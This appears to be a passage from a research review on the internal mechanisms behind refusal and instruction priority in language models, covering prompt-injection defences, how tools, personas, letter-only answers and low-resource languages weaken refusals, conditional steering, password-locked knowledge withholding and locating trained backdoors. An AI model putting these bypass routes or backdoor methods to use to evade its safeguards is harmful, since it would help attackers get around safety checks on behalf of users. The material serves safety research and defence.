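Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested whether the system prompt has any special authority by writing 41 pairs of incompatible constraints. They put one constraint in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, and compared the outcome with a version that had both in the user's message. They also swapped the constraints, so that a model's general preference for, say, plain text over JSON would not be mistaken for a tendency to follow the system prompt or the user.

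Gemma-4-31B followed a constraint 45 percentage points more often when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's turn. Llama-3.1-8B followed it 29 points less often with the system prompt, and two of the eight models showed almost no difference. One of these two, Gemma-3-27B, has a chat template that places the system prompt inside the user's turn, which may explain its result.

A classifier using Llama's activations at the last token of the prompt predicted which side would win with 97% accuracy. A second classifier, which was given only the pair of constraints, their wording style and which one was in the system prompt, reached 80%. Balp-Straffon and colleagues treat the 17 extra points as information beyond the surface features of the prompt. But the second classifier added up the influence of each fact separately, so it couldn't represent Llama's tendency to produce plain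 text whichever side requests it. In that case, the winner depends on the combination of the pair and which constraint is in the system prompt. Some of the extra accuracy may come from such tendencies.

The team also tried to change which instruction the model followed. It fitted a direction for each of four of the conflicts and added their average in layer 12. This raised the share of coherent answers that followed the system prompt from 13% to 53%. Counting only coherent answers matters because, with another direction, 28% of outputs seemed to follow the system prompt but 98% of outputs were repetitive loops.

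Steering increased compliance with the system prompt in two of the conflicts, bulleted against numbered lists and two ways of opening a greeting, whichever option the system prompt asked for. For JSON against plain text and past against present tense, it helped when the system prompt asked for one option but did almost nothing when it asked for the other. A general push towards obeying the system prompt should help with either option, so in these two conflicts the direction may just favour one format or tense. The researchers fitted and tested the direction on the same four conflicts, so it may not work on others.

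A direction's success at predicting the winner was a poor guide to how well it steered the model. The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance with the system prompt to only 16%. The four directions for individual conflicts gave 11% to 26% compliance when used alone, compared with 40% for their average at the same strength.

A model can rank instructions by their source only if it correctly represents who is speaking. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) measured this with classifiers trained on ordinary web text placed inside different role tags. The same kind of text appeared under every tag, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. When they were then applied to text whose style suggested a different role from its tag, they mostly identified the role that matched the style. If a user's message is written like the model's own reasoning,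 the model may therefore internally represent it as reasoning. Position in the prompt and plain statements about who is speaking had similar effects. A model that obeys the wrong source may thus have an intact ranking of sources but misidentify the speaker. Similarly, a model that would refuse a harmful request may comply because it fails to recognise the harm.

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, changed how strongly the system prompt and the user's instruction each influence the answer. For each attention head, they calculated how much each of the two contributed to the score of the first word of the answer. In every head where the user's instruction contributed more, they amplified what the head copies from the system prompt and weakened what it copies from the user's instruction, without changing the attention patterns.

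In one set of conflicts, this raised the share of answers that followed the system prompt from 7% to 86% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 5% to 92% in the 70-billion-parameter version. Adding a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to always follow the constraint raised the share to only 11% and 32%, respectively.

The researchers choose which text the intervention favours, so it doesn't depend on the model having any notion of rank. They showed this with user messages that contained both instructions and attributed them to people of different rank, such as a chief executive and an intern. Llama-3.1-8B followed the higher-ranking person's instruction 42% of the time. Weakening that instruction and amplifying the other one cut this to 15%. The content that heads copy from each instruction therefore strongly influences which one the model follows, but the experiment doesn't identify a component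 that determines which source should have priority.

### Whether this machinery is separate from refusal

In tests by Du and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B refused nearly all plain harmful requests but followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts over things like format. A model can therefore learn to refuse reliably without learning to respect the system prompt. This evidence is behavioural, so the two abilities could still rely on some of the same components.

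Prompt injection provides a closer test. An attacker hides instructions in outside content, such as a web page that the model retrieves with a tool. *CounterSteer* (2026) describes a direction fitted to pairs of runs that differ only in whether the model follows the hidden instruction. Subtracting this direction from every token of a tool's output lowered the success rate of new attacks from 21–100% to 0–17% across five models. The models kept at least 93% of their performance on harmless work, although performance fell more on tasks that required reasoning about the tool's output.

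The direction was less effective when an attacker only wanted to change a detail of a legitimate action, such as the recipient of a payment. The defence held in 13 of 18 such cases. The researchers could read the model's decision from its activations as it wrote the detail, but not at the earlier points they examined. Obeying a hidden command and copying a false detail therefore probably involve different steps.

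*Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (Siu, Pavlovich and colleagues, 2026) found that models in three of four families still resisted instructions hidden in outside content when their refusal was suppressed. This makes sense if models usually resist by carrying on with the user's task, which requires no refusal. The result also means that a model's resistance to injected instructions is no evidence that it still refuses harmful requests. A separate experiment is needed to test whether suppressing resistance to injection would leave refusal intact.

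Even if instruction-following and refusal are largely separate, instructions can affect refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* split a multiple-choice prompt into an instruction to answer with a single letter and a sentence that gives the model a role. On questions that Llama-3.1-8B mostly refused, the instruction cut the probability of starting a refusal from about 0.5 to 0.05. The role sentence alone left it between 0.34 and 0.52. The instruction had the same effect in the system prompt and in the user's message, so the constraint itself seems to cause the drop, not the authority of its source.

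Ablating the heads that select the letter raised the probability of refusal only slightly, from under 0.01 to about 0.05, so competition from those heads explains just part of the missing refusals. The instruction might also weaken the refusal signal earlier, or other heads might take over the choice of letter.

Refusals that a developer requests may overlap more with instruction-following than refusals learned in training do. That would fit with Marbut and colleagues' finding that a single expert's direction had a much weaker effect in GPT-OSS-20B under a long system prompt. A direct test would be to ablate the direction for harmful requests and check whether a bank's assistant still declines to write a poem.

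## Testing whether ordinary context operates the switch

Ordinary changes to a prompt, such as asking for a single-letter answer, adding a tool or changing the language, can stop a model from refusing a request, even when they aren't meant to. Researchers test whether these changes switch off a component by comparing its activity on the same request with and without the change.

Suppose again that a model refuses when its projection on the refusal direction is at least 3, and that a request gives a projection of 4.6 in conversation. A tool description could stop the refusal in three ways. The component could become barely active, so that the projection falls to 1. The threshold for refusal could rise to 5 while the projection stays at 4.6. Or other components could take over, either by carrying the signal in place of the usual ones or by competing with refusal to determine the answer.

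If the component's output had dropped, copying its projection from the conversation into the run with the tool would restore the refusal. If the threshold had moved instead, copying the projection would change nothing, because it would already be 4.6. If other components control refusal when the tool is present, ablating the ones that matter in conversation should have little effect in that run.

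A weaker signal and a higher threshold are easy to confuse. If the model represents harm along a different direction when it has a tool, a reading along the original direction no longer measures the same thing.

### Giving the model a tool

Rodríguez and colleagues took harmful requests from AgentHarm, a public collection of tasks that require tools, and moved from conversation to tool use in steps. The request itself stayed the same, and only the system prompt, the list of tools and a closing instruction changed. They tested eight models, including these two:

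| Setting | Refusals, Llama-3.1-8B | Refusals, Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain conversation | 94.1% | 93.5% |
| System prompt urging tool use, but no tools | 96.3% | 94.0% |
| Tools listed, instruction to answer in prose | 55.1% | 87.1% |
| The same, with a system prompt urging tool use | 39.5% | 85.0% |
| Tools listed, instruction to use them | 9.6% | 78.0% |

The two models look equally safe in conversation, but with tools one refuses eight times as often as the other. Urging the model to use tools had little effect when it had no tools. Listing the tools accounted for about 65% of the total drop in Llama and 55% in Gemma, even though the closing instruction was still to write prose.

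Some of the drop in refusals may have little to do with harm. A model without tools cannot carry out these tasks, so it has a second reason to decline. The researchers left out refusals that mentioned only missing tools, but Llama refused without giving any reason in 65% of its conversational responses to harmful requests. By the same count, it refused about 32% of the harmless requests. The scoring also differed, since a language model judged the conversational answers while a program checked for tool calls.

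Llama's 9.6% also comes from a single exchange. In a separate test on the full set of harmful requests, Llama refused 32% when it could act over several turns, compared with 7.5% in one turn. For each of the other seven models, the two refusal rates differed by about 7 percentage points or less.

A smaller experiment is closer to the patient-records example. Rodríguez and colleagues wrote 250 scenarios in which a user asks the model to send someone's private information to a third party. The system prompt forbade disclosing such information to unauthorised recipients. Llama refused 99.6% of the requests in conversation but 0.4% when it had a tool, while Gemma-4-12B's refusal rate fell from 56% to 48%. A model that sends the information also disobeys the developer, so this failure involves instruction-following as well as refusal.

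### Whether the threshold moves

To find out what had changed inside the models, the team computed a harm direction in each setting from the activations just before the answer. In Llama, the direction computed from conversation ranked a harmful request above a harmless one 95% of the time in conversation and 81% of the time with tools. Across the eight models, the figure with tools ranged from 76% to 91%, so the models still carry information about harm in that setting. This test is fairly easy to pass, though, because the words of the request are still in the prompt and a direction can respond to vocabulary.

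The team then compared requests with similar readings on the harm direction. With tools, refusals went from rare to common as readings rose over a narrow range, whereas in conversation they were frequent at all readings. In five of the eight models, even the harmful requests with the lowest readings were above the refusal threshold in conversation. Among the third of requests with the lowest readings, refusal rates were between 43 and 98 percentage points lower with tools than in conversation. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that tools raise the threshold at which recognised harm leads to refusal.

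Tools also lowered the harm reading for 81% to 100% of requests in the models without experts. But activations shifted about as far along random directions, so the tools seem to have changed the model's state generally, not just the harm reading. Comparing requests with equal harm readings controls for this shift.

It does not solve the problem that the harm direction changes between settings. In Llama, the directions for the two settings had a cosine of only 0.22, while two estimates for one setting, each made from a separate half of its data, had a cosine of 0.99. A reading of 2 may therefore mean different things in the two settings.

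The harm direction was also nearly parallel to the refusal direction in most of the models. The team measured both just before the answer, where Zhao and colleagues had found that activations differ mainly according to how the model is about to respond. The "harm" reading may therefore partly reflect the decision to refuse, which alone would produce a sharp step from answering to refusing. There is good evidence that models refuse less readily at a given reading, but it is uncertain whether this is because they recognise the same harm and apply a stricter threshold for refusing.

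A smaller margin above the threshold would also make refusals easier to disrupt. When the researchers ablated a refusal direction by increasing amounts, tool refusals failed before conversational ones on most requests that a model had refused in both settings. Adversarial prompts also broke tool refusals sooner.

### Whether different neurons carry the signal

Rodríguez and colleagues next calculated how much each neuron in four late layers contributes to the harm direction. If neuron $j$ has activation $a_j$ and output vector $o_j$, and $r$ is a harm direction computed from both settings together, its contribution is

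$$\Delta s_j = \big(\bar a_j^{\text{harmful}} - \bar a_j^{\text{harmless}}\big)\,(o_j \cdot r).$$

Suppose a neuron has an average activation of 2 on harmful requests and 0.5 on harmless ones, and its output vector has a component of 0.4 along $r$. The neuron contributes $(2 - 0.5) \times 0.4 = 0.6$ to the difference along $r$ between harmful and harmless requests. The output vector is part of the weights, so if the neuron contributes only 0.1 when a tool is present, the gap between its average activations must have shrunk.

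In Llama, the neurons' contributions in the two settings had a rank correlation of 0.12, compared with 0.98 between two halves of the data from one setting. The team selected the neurons that contributed much more in one setting than in the other, then replaced their activations with the average for harmless requests. In all seven models without experts, sets of 800 or more neurons selected for one setting lowered the harm projection in that setting more than neurons selected for the other setting did. The largest sets had 8,000 neurons, which in Llama is about 14% of the neurons in the four layers.

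These ablations measured the harm signal, not refusal. Nobody tested whether removing the neurons selected for tool use would make a model with tools refuse less. The residual stream is a sum, so removing neurons that contribute more to the harm signal in one setting should reduce the signal more in that setting. So the experiment mainly confirms that the difference carries over to requests the team had not used to select the neurons.

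Attention heads did not separate by setting as the neurons did. In 8 of 28 comparisons, the heads selected for one setting lowered the harm signal in that setting less than the heads selected for the other setting did. In gpt-oss-20b, the one mixture-of-experts model, the neurons did not separate consistently either. In dense transformers, a tool seems to change which neurons carry information about harm, but it is unclear whether this is why the models stop refusing.

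### Restoring the signal that tools weaken

Gupta and colleagues tested more directly whether the refusal signal weakens. They wrote a conversational version of each harmful request and versions with tools, then copied the projection onto the refusal direction from the conversational run into the tool run. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests it refused in conversation led to unsafe tool calls.

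| Model | Refusal projection with tools | Unsafe calls prevented by restoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Lower | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | Lower | 20% |
| Command R7B | Lower | 34% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Lower | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Unchanged | 13% |

A low projection predicted unsafe calls fairly well in all five models, with scores from 0.76 to 0.86. If the low projection were the main cause, restoring it should have prevented most of the calls, but it did so only in Gemma. Gemma had made only about 39 unsafe calls, and its direction badly failed the standard check on harmless prompts, so the patch may have disrupted tool use in general.

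When patching did prevent an unsafe call, the model usually made no call at all. Of the calls the patched models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The direction therefore seems to influence whether a model makes a call much more than which call it makes.

In Llama-3.1-70B the projection had barely fallen, so there was little to restore. The model's conversational and tool directions had a cosine of only 0.21, similar to the 0.26 that Rodríguez and colleagues found for harm directions in the same model. Two groups using different prompts agree that Llama's activations are organised differently when it has tools. A signal that weakened along the tool direction might not show up along the conversational one.

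The tool versions in this comparison name particular tools, so differences in wording could account for some of the change. Ordinary text can also make a model more careful. Among requests that the models refused in conversation, safety reminders in the system prompt reduced the rate of unsafe calls from 37% to 11% in Llama-3.1-70B and from 25% to 3% in Gemma. In Qwen, the rate was still 39%, down from 63%.

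*Before Retrieval Begins* also found that the link between written refusals and tool calls depends on the model. It trained several models on plain-text refusals to test whether they would make fewer harmful calls. Some kept at least 95% of their harmless calls, but two stopped making harmless calls and another repeated tool-call tokens. Refusing in words and refusing to act may therefore share some mechanisms in certain models without being the same behaviour.

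### Stating a harmful purpose

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a case in which context makes a model withhold information. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-choice test. When the researchers put a sentence before each question saying that the user would do something harmful with the answer, its accuracy fell to 48.1%. Claude withheld information it had, although this wasn't a refusal in the usual sense because it still chose an answer.

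Guessing between two options would give about 50% accuracy, so under this "harm pressure" Claude seems to stop favouring the right answer rather than consistently choose the wrong one. It still seems to represent which answer is right, because a feature for correct answers remained more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases.

Claude normally selects an answer through attention heads. A head calculates a query at the current position and a key at every earlier position, and it attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. If the query consists of features $q_m$ with activations $a_m$, and the key consists of features $k_n$ with activations $b_n$, the attention score is

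$$\text{score} = \sum_m \sum_n a_m b_n\,(q_m \cdot k_n).$$

In these heads, each pairing of a query feature with a key feature can raise or lower the attention score. A query feature for needing an answer combines with a key feature for correct answers to raise attention to the right option. Under harm pressure, a query feature that the researchers call "refuse and redirect" combines with key features for harmful content to lower that attention. This query feature is also active in ordinary conversations where the model detects harm and suggests an alternative.

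Some invented scores show how this can reverse the choice:

| | Correct option | Wrong option |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution from seeking the correct answer | 3 | 1 |
| Contribution from refusal and harm features | −3 | −0.5 |
| Total | 0 | 0.5 |

Suppressing the refuse-and-redirect feature removes the second row and leaves scores of 3 and 1, so the head attends to the correct option again. In Claude, suppressing this one feature restored accuracy to 93%. Suppressing it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads had the same effect, which is good evidence that it acts through attention. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the recovery, because damage would not produce correct answers.

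Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct option did not reliably restore accuracy. The researchers suggest that several features across many layers may represent harm. In the example, if the suppressed feature accounted for only 0.4 of the 3 points, the correct option's score would rise to 0.4, still below the competing score of 0.5. These features all act through the same refuse-and-redirect query, so removing the query removes their combined effect.

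Raising harm detection on the wrong option instead restored accuracy to 81%. This fits the same account, because the head compares the two options. Lowering the wrong option's score by 1, for example, would bring it to −0.5, below the correct option's 0. The account is incomplete, because the researchers also found interactions with parts of the activation that their features did not capture.

Attribution graphs take attention patterns as given, and this result fills that gap by showing that a change in the text activates a refusal feature, which changes what the heads attend to. The base model kept its 100% accuracy under harm pressure, so post-training must have either created the behaviour or extended an existing mechanism to these questions. The researchers describe the work as preliminary. A sentence about the user's purpose also changes what a sensible answer would be, even if the question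 is worded the same.

### Playing a character

A persona can make a model decline for different reasons. Isaac Kauvar at Anthropic (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a system prompt saying it was a preschool student, then asked for the square root of 27. Claude said it didn't know and suggested playing with blocks. It answered correctly without a system prompt or in the role of a graduate student.

An attribution graph linked "preschool student" to features for young children, then to features for playing a child, and finally to features for "I don't know". A feature for hard problems also contributed, but it wasn't enough to stop an answer by itself, because it was also active when the model answered as the graduate student. It was inactive for the square root of 25, which the model answered as the preschooler, and activating it artificially made the model more likely to decline in that role.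 Whether the model declined therefore depended on both the persona and the difficulty of the question.

This is one graph for one prompt, and it concerns a model saying it doesn't know something. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* finds that this overlaps only partly with refusal for harm, so a persona that activates "I don't know" features could leave refusals of harmful requests unchanged.

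In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) computed a direction for a compliant persona and added it to Llama-3.1-8B at layer 20. This cut refusals of harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, but only 42% of the outputs clearly complied, while 56% were incoherent or leaked only part of the harmful content. Removing the persona direction at the same layer restored refusals to 96.8%, but removing a random direction did not help.

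Zhong and Li conclude that persona controls whether a refusal signal reaches the output. Their experiment shows that adding a direction to the residual stream can block refusal, but not that an ordinary persona prompt does. Removing the direction at the layer where it was added simply cancels the intervention. Removing it two layers later restored 86% of refusals, and removing it four layers later restored about half. Even these later removals partly cancel the intervention, because the residual stream carries the added direction forward.

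*Persona Non Grata* (2026) gives direct reason to doubt that system prompts and steering are equivalent. It compared 24 personas in Llama-3.1-8B, using system prompts in one test and steering in the other. System prompts kept the model's activations aligned with the refusal direction, while steering moved them away from it. The order of the personas from safest to least safe under steering was the reverse of the order under system prompts.

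Ordinary personas can make models refuse less in some cases and more in others. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models with an assigned persona answered more harmful requests at first and also refused more harmless ones. As conversations grew longer, their refusal rate for harmful requests moved closer to that of models without a persona. Switching off a refusal component would not explain the extra refusals of harmless requests.

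### Requiring a single letter

An instruction to answer with a letter may stop the model from forming the refusal signal, or the model may form the signal and then override it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* has evidence for both. In Llama-3.1-8B, questions that the model usually refused in open form had a cosine of about 0.11 with the refusal direction at layer 11. The multiple-choice versions had a cosine of about 0.035, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts.

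The researchers also estimated which word the model favoured at each layer. In the open form, the probability of refusal rose gradually from about layer 11. In multiple choice, the correct letter became much more likely between layers 15 and 18, while the probability of refusal stayed near zero. According to them, a fast route to an answer suppresses the slower build-up of refusal.

The heads whose ablation brought back a small share of refusals are in layers 24 to 31, which cannot affect layer 11 while the model reads the prompt. Competition from these heads therefore cannot have caused the weak signal at layer 11. Something earlier must have weakened it, and the heads probably add a second obstacle.

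Besides lacking the instruction to give a letter, the open prompts have no answer options, a different system prompt and, for 13% to 43% of questions depending on the subject, new wording. The lower cosine may come from any of these differences. The team did not restore the signal to see whether the model would refuse again, and the effect was much weaker in Qwen3-8B.

### Guidance for responding to distress

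In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) ran such a restoration test on model responses to people who disclose suicidal thoughts, where refusing can itself be harmful. They tested the effect of adding a protocol, developed with clinicians, with instructions for acknowledging the disclosure and directing the person to support.

They computed a refusal direction from general harmful and harmless instructions unrelated to suicide. Ablating it nearly eliminated Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of these disclosures, so the model uses some of the same machinery to refuse them. The protocol lowered the projection on this direction in both Llama and Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. In runs without the protocol, they then subtracted the average drop, and in runs with the protocol, they added it back.

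| Condition, on posts from one support forum | Refusals, Phi-4-mini | Refusals, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No protocol | 35.3% | 34.0% |
| No protocol, projection lowered | 15.2% | 14.9% |
| With protocol | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| With protocol, projection restored | 10.5% | 0.5% |

In Phi-4-mini, the intervention worked in both directions, and random shifts of the same size did not reproduce the effect. The same pattern appeared on two other sets of posts, where restoring the projection raised refusals above their level without the protocol. The projection also fell in Llama, but restoring it had no effect, and random shifts lowered refusals about as much as the chosen shift did. The protocol must therefore have changed something else in Llama.

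Phi-4-mini provides some of the best evidence that ordinary text can weaken a refusal component and that this affects behaviour, but the component accounts for only part of the protocol's benefit. A judge model found problems such as inattention or inaccurate information in 45% of Phi's responses without the protocol and 3% with it. Restoring the refusal signal with the protocol in place raised the rate only to 4%, whereas ablating the refusal direction without the protocol raised it from 45% to 71%. The protocol evidently teaches the model how to respond well, which removing refusal does not.

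### Changing the language

Translating a request is a looser test of context because it changes every word, though a good translation should keep the meaning. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated 385 harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart of similar structure, and tested three models in 18 languages. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% of the harmful requests in the languages with the most training data, and more than 70% in languages with less.

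For most languages, a classifier could still separate harmful from harmless requests, but the activations often did not extend far enough along the English refusal direction. The researchers describe this as an intact mechanism that the request fails to trigger. In some of the languages with the least data, the classifier's accuracy approached chance in the late layers, so the model may not detect the harm at all.

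The high rates may overstate the attack's success because the team counted any coherent answer that wasn't a refusal, even if the model had misunderstood the request and written something irrelevant. The team also did not restore the refusal signal in these languages.

Ifebi and colleagues attribute the weak signal to harm directions that point away from the English ones. But in the languages with the most data, the harm directions were already 40° to 65° from the English ones and the models still mostly refused, so misalignment of that size evidently does not prevent refusal. Some of the misalignment may also come from estimating the directions with classifiers, as in the work on refusal registers.

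*Decided Upstream, Written Late* found much closer agreement in Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model built for English and major Indian languages. In the middle of the network, harm directions for English and the Indian languages had an average cosine of 0.90. But the difference between harmful and harmless requests was larger in English, with a length of 37 compared with 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. A weaker signal along a shared direction might not be enough to trigger a refusal.

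The researchers tested this by adding the harm direction at every step while the model wrote its answer. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests in Indian languages that it had previously answered, compared with about 13% when they added a random direction instead. Adding the harm direction also made it refuse 4% of harmless requests. The researchers did not match the amount they added to the difference between languages, so the test shows that adding more of the harm direction can restore refusal, but not that the shortfall in Indian languages caused the model to answer.

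The model may also recognise harm with experts that are shared across languages but produce the refusal with different ones in each language. In the middle of the network, the experts whose use correlated most with harm overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages, at 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the last layer the overlap was 0.03, no higher than chance. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not exchange the experts' outputs between languages.

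### Sorting the cases

Several cases fit more than one outcome, and the same model can appear under different outcomes. For example, Llama-3.1-8B has a weaker refusal signal both when it must give a letter and when it has the clinicians' protocol, but restoring the signal did not bring refusals back under the protocol. The table leaves out Zhong and Li's compliant persona because they added it by steering instead of changing the text.

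| Change in the text | Outcome that fits best | Evidence | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, in four of the five models tested by Gupta and colleagues | Component goes quiet | Refusal projection falls | Restoring it prevents most unsafe calls only in Gemma |
| Clinicians' protocol, Phi-4-mini (Goel and colleagues) | Component goes quiet | Lowering and restoring the signal both change refusals | The same test fails in Llama |
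| Single-letter answer, Llama-3.1-8B (*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*) | Component goes quiet, and answer heads compete | Weaker signal in an early layer; ablating the heads restores a few refusals | No test that restores the signal |
| Language with less training data (Ifebi and colleagues) | Component goes quiet | Harm is often readable but the refusal signal is weak | Some answers may reflect misunderstanding |
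| Tools, in the eight models tested by Rodríguez and colleagues | Threshold moves, and partly different neurons carry the harm signal | Fewer refusals at similar harm readings | Neuron ablations did not measure refusal |
| Harmful purpose, Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | Other components take over | Suppressing one refusal feature restores correct answers | Preliminary, and about wrong answers instead of refusals |
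| Preschool persona, Claude 3.5 Haiku (Anthropic) | Other components take over | Child features activate "I don't know" features | One prompt, unrelated to harm |
| Indian languages, Sarvam-30B (*Decided Upstream, Written Late*) | Component goes quiet, and other experts take over | Weaker harm signal; little overlap between experts in the last layer | No exchange of experts between languages |

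## Switches that are trained in or added on purpose

In an ordinary model, researchers have to infer from incomplete evidence that a piece of text has switched a component off. When they build a switch into a model, they know what triggers it and what it should change. They can use such models to learn what the evidence looks like when a switch is known to exist.

The simplest context switch built in by design is a password. *Seamless Deception* (2026) studies models that withhold what they know about a subject unless the prompt contains a secret password. The question and the weights stay the same, so whether the model answers depends only on the password. However, the behaviour doesn't show which components the password acts on.

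### A switch added while the model runs

Adding a refusal vector makes a model refuse harmless requests along with harmful ones. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, therefore made the addition depend on a second vector. The condition vector $c$ separates one class of prompts from the rest, and the behaviour vector $v$ induces refusal. If $h$ is the model's activation, the method computes

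$$h' = h + f\,\alpha\,v, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{sim}(h, \text{proj}_c h) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\text{proj}_c h$ is the part of $h$ that lies along $c$, sim is cosine similarity, $\theta$ is the threshold and $\alpha$ sets the strength.

Suppose $c = (1, 0)$ and $\theta = 0.6$. A harmful request gives the activation (4, 3). Its projection onto $c$ is (4, 0), and the cosine between the activation and this projection is $16/(5 \times 4) = 0.8$, so $f = 1$. A harmless request gives (5, 12), with a cosine of $25/(13 \times 5) \approx 0.38$, so $f = 0$. Suppose also that both requests have a projection of 1 on the refusal direction, that the model refuses at 3 or above, and that adding $\alpha v$ raises this projection by 4. The harmful request's projection rises to 5 and the model refuses it, while the harmless request's projection stays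 at 1. Ordinary steering would have raised both to 5.

The activation (−4, 3) points away from $c$ but also scores 0.8, because the formula compares it with its part along $c$, which is (−4, 0). Lee and colleagues also used a search to choose whether the condition counts as met above or below the threshold. In Hermes 2 Pro, a chat model built on Llama 3, the method added refusal when the similarity fell below 0.048, so harmful prompts matched the "harmful" vector less closely than harmless ones did. A condition vector can evidently sort prompts without representing the condition it is named after.

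The switch separated harmful requests from harmless ones well. In Hermes 2 Pro, refusals of harmful requests rose from 19.3% to 83.3%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. In a small Qwen 1.5 model, the first figure rose from 45.8% to 90.7% and the second from zero to 2.2%. The pattern held in all seven models the team tested. However, the harmless prompts used to build and test the vector all came from Alpaca. Noël's word-count classifier could separate a similar pair of collections almost perfectly, so the switch may partly respond to vocabulary. Harmless requests worded like harmful ones would be a harder test.

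Reversing the comparison makes a model refuse everything outside one subject, which could limit a bank's assistant to banking. This worked better for subjects that differ clearly from the others. In most categories, it also worked better than instructing the model to refuse everything else.

Conditional steering is a useful standard because its failures are easy to interpret. If a jailbreak lowered the similarity from 0.8 to 0.5, the method would not add the refusal vector, and the model would comply. Adding the vector by hand would restore the refusal. A researcher who claims that context has switched off a refusal component in an ordinary model should likewise be able to show that the component is inactive in that context and that reactivating it restores the refusal.

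*AlphaSteer* (2025) later replaced the fixed vector and threshold with a learned steering rule. It trains the rule under a null-space constraint, so the rule should add nothing to the activations of harmless requests. For example, if those activations varied only along (1, 0), a rule that depended only on the second coordinate would leave them all unchanged. Real activations vary in many directions, so the constraint can hold only approximately.

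### Finding the parts behind a backdoor

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has built into a model's weights to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. According to TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, Microsoft researchers planted one by modifying just a handful of dormant neurons.

*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained backdoors into Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, then searched for the model components responsible. One backdoor made the model refuse, another made it comply with harmful requests, and a third made it misclassify news articles. *SafeSeek* also ran the same search on the models' ordinary safety training.

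The search gives each component $u$ an adjustable number $z_u$ and multiplies the component's output by

$$m_u = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \text{sigmoid}(z_u) > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If $z_u = 0.4$, it gives about 0.6 and the component stays on. If $z_u$ falls to −0.4, it gives about 0.4 and the component goes off. A jump from on to off has no slope for training to follow. The method therefore runs the model with the on-or-off values but uses the sigmoid's slope to adjust each $z_u$. Training favours masks that change the chosen behaviour, preserve other answers and switch off few components. Because the method adjusts all the masks together, it can find pairs of heads that matter only in combination.

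These are the results for Llama. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The "target rate" is how often the backdoor worked or, for safety training, how often the model gave a harmful answer.

| Removed behaviour | Share of components removed | Target rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor: refusal | 0.42% of neurons | 100% → 0% | 68.8 → 67.2 |
| Backdoor: harmful compliance | 0.13% of neurons | 90.6% → 5.5% | 69.4 → 67.9 |
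| Backdoor: misclassification | 0.14% of neurons | 100% → 15.2% | 69.7 → 66.4 |
| Safety training | 3.03% of heads, 0.79% of neurons | 0.8% → 96.9% | 69.7 → 64.2 |
| Safety training, neurons only | 0.32% of neurons | 0.8% → 96.1% | 69.7 → 64.2 |

Yu and colleagues count every output of a weight matrix as a neuron, including outputs in the attention layers, so these shares cannot be compared with counts of MLP neurons.

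Removing the refusal backdoor also restored normal answers. On prompts with the trigger, the overlap between the model's answers and reference answers rose from 2.9% to 52.7%, close to the 50.1% for the model that never had the backdoor. This check matters because a cruder version of the search also cut the backdoor's rate to 0%, but damaged the model so badly that it could no longer solve any maths problems.

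The safety result generalises fairly well. On AgentHarm, which the team had not used in the search, removing the selected heads and neurons raised harmful answers from 7.9% to 81.5%. The results show less clearly how backdoors differ from ordinary safety training. The set of neurons whose removal ended refusal was smaller than the set behind the refusal backdoor (0.32% against 0.42%), so size doesn't distinguish the two. But removing safety training lowered MMLU scores more than removing a backdoor did, at least in these tests. Llama lost 5.5 points, compared with 1.5 to 3.3 for the backdoors, and Qwen lost 2.2, compared with at most 1.5. This suggests that the parts behind refusal contribute more to other abilities than the parts behind a backdoor do.

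Yu and colleagues also searched for small circuits that could produce each behaviour with everything else switched off. In Llama, a circuit with 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons gave no harmful answers. But the reported test used only harmful requests, so a circuit that refused everything or wrote nonsense would also have passed. The circuit also differs from the set of components whose removal ended refusal, which had about ten times as many heads and about half as many neurons.

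The overlap figures are harder to reconcile with the team's description of the backdoor circuits as orthogonal to the components for normal abilities. The circuit that could produce Llama's refusal backdoor by itself contained 1.7% of the neurons, and nearly all of these remained in the cleaned model, which no longer had the backdoor. The neurons that the team removed were therefore necessary for the backdoor in the full model, but most of them were not part of the circuit that could produce it alone.

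The sets can still help preserve safety during further training. When the team trained Llama further to be helpful but froze its safety components, the share of harmless responses on one test fell from 95.0% to 94.0%, compared with 89.3% after ordinary further training. Wei and colleagues had found that freezing safety-critical weights did not stop further training from undoing refusals. The results may differ because training intended to undo refusals favours changes to other weights that bypass the frozen ones, while training for helpfulness does not.

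### Why a narrow trigger is easier to isolate

A trigger is usually a pattern that almost never occurs in other text, so a few components can specialise in detecting it. Harmful requests share no such pattern. Requests for a bomb recipe and a scam email have hardly any words in common, and recognising both as harmful takes much of the model's general understanding.

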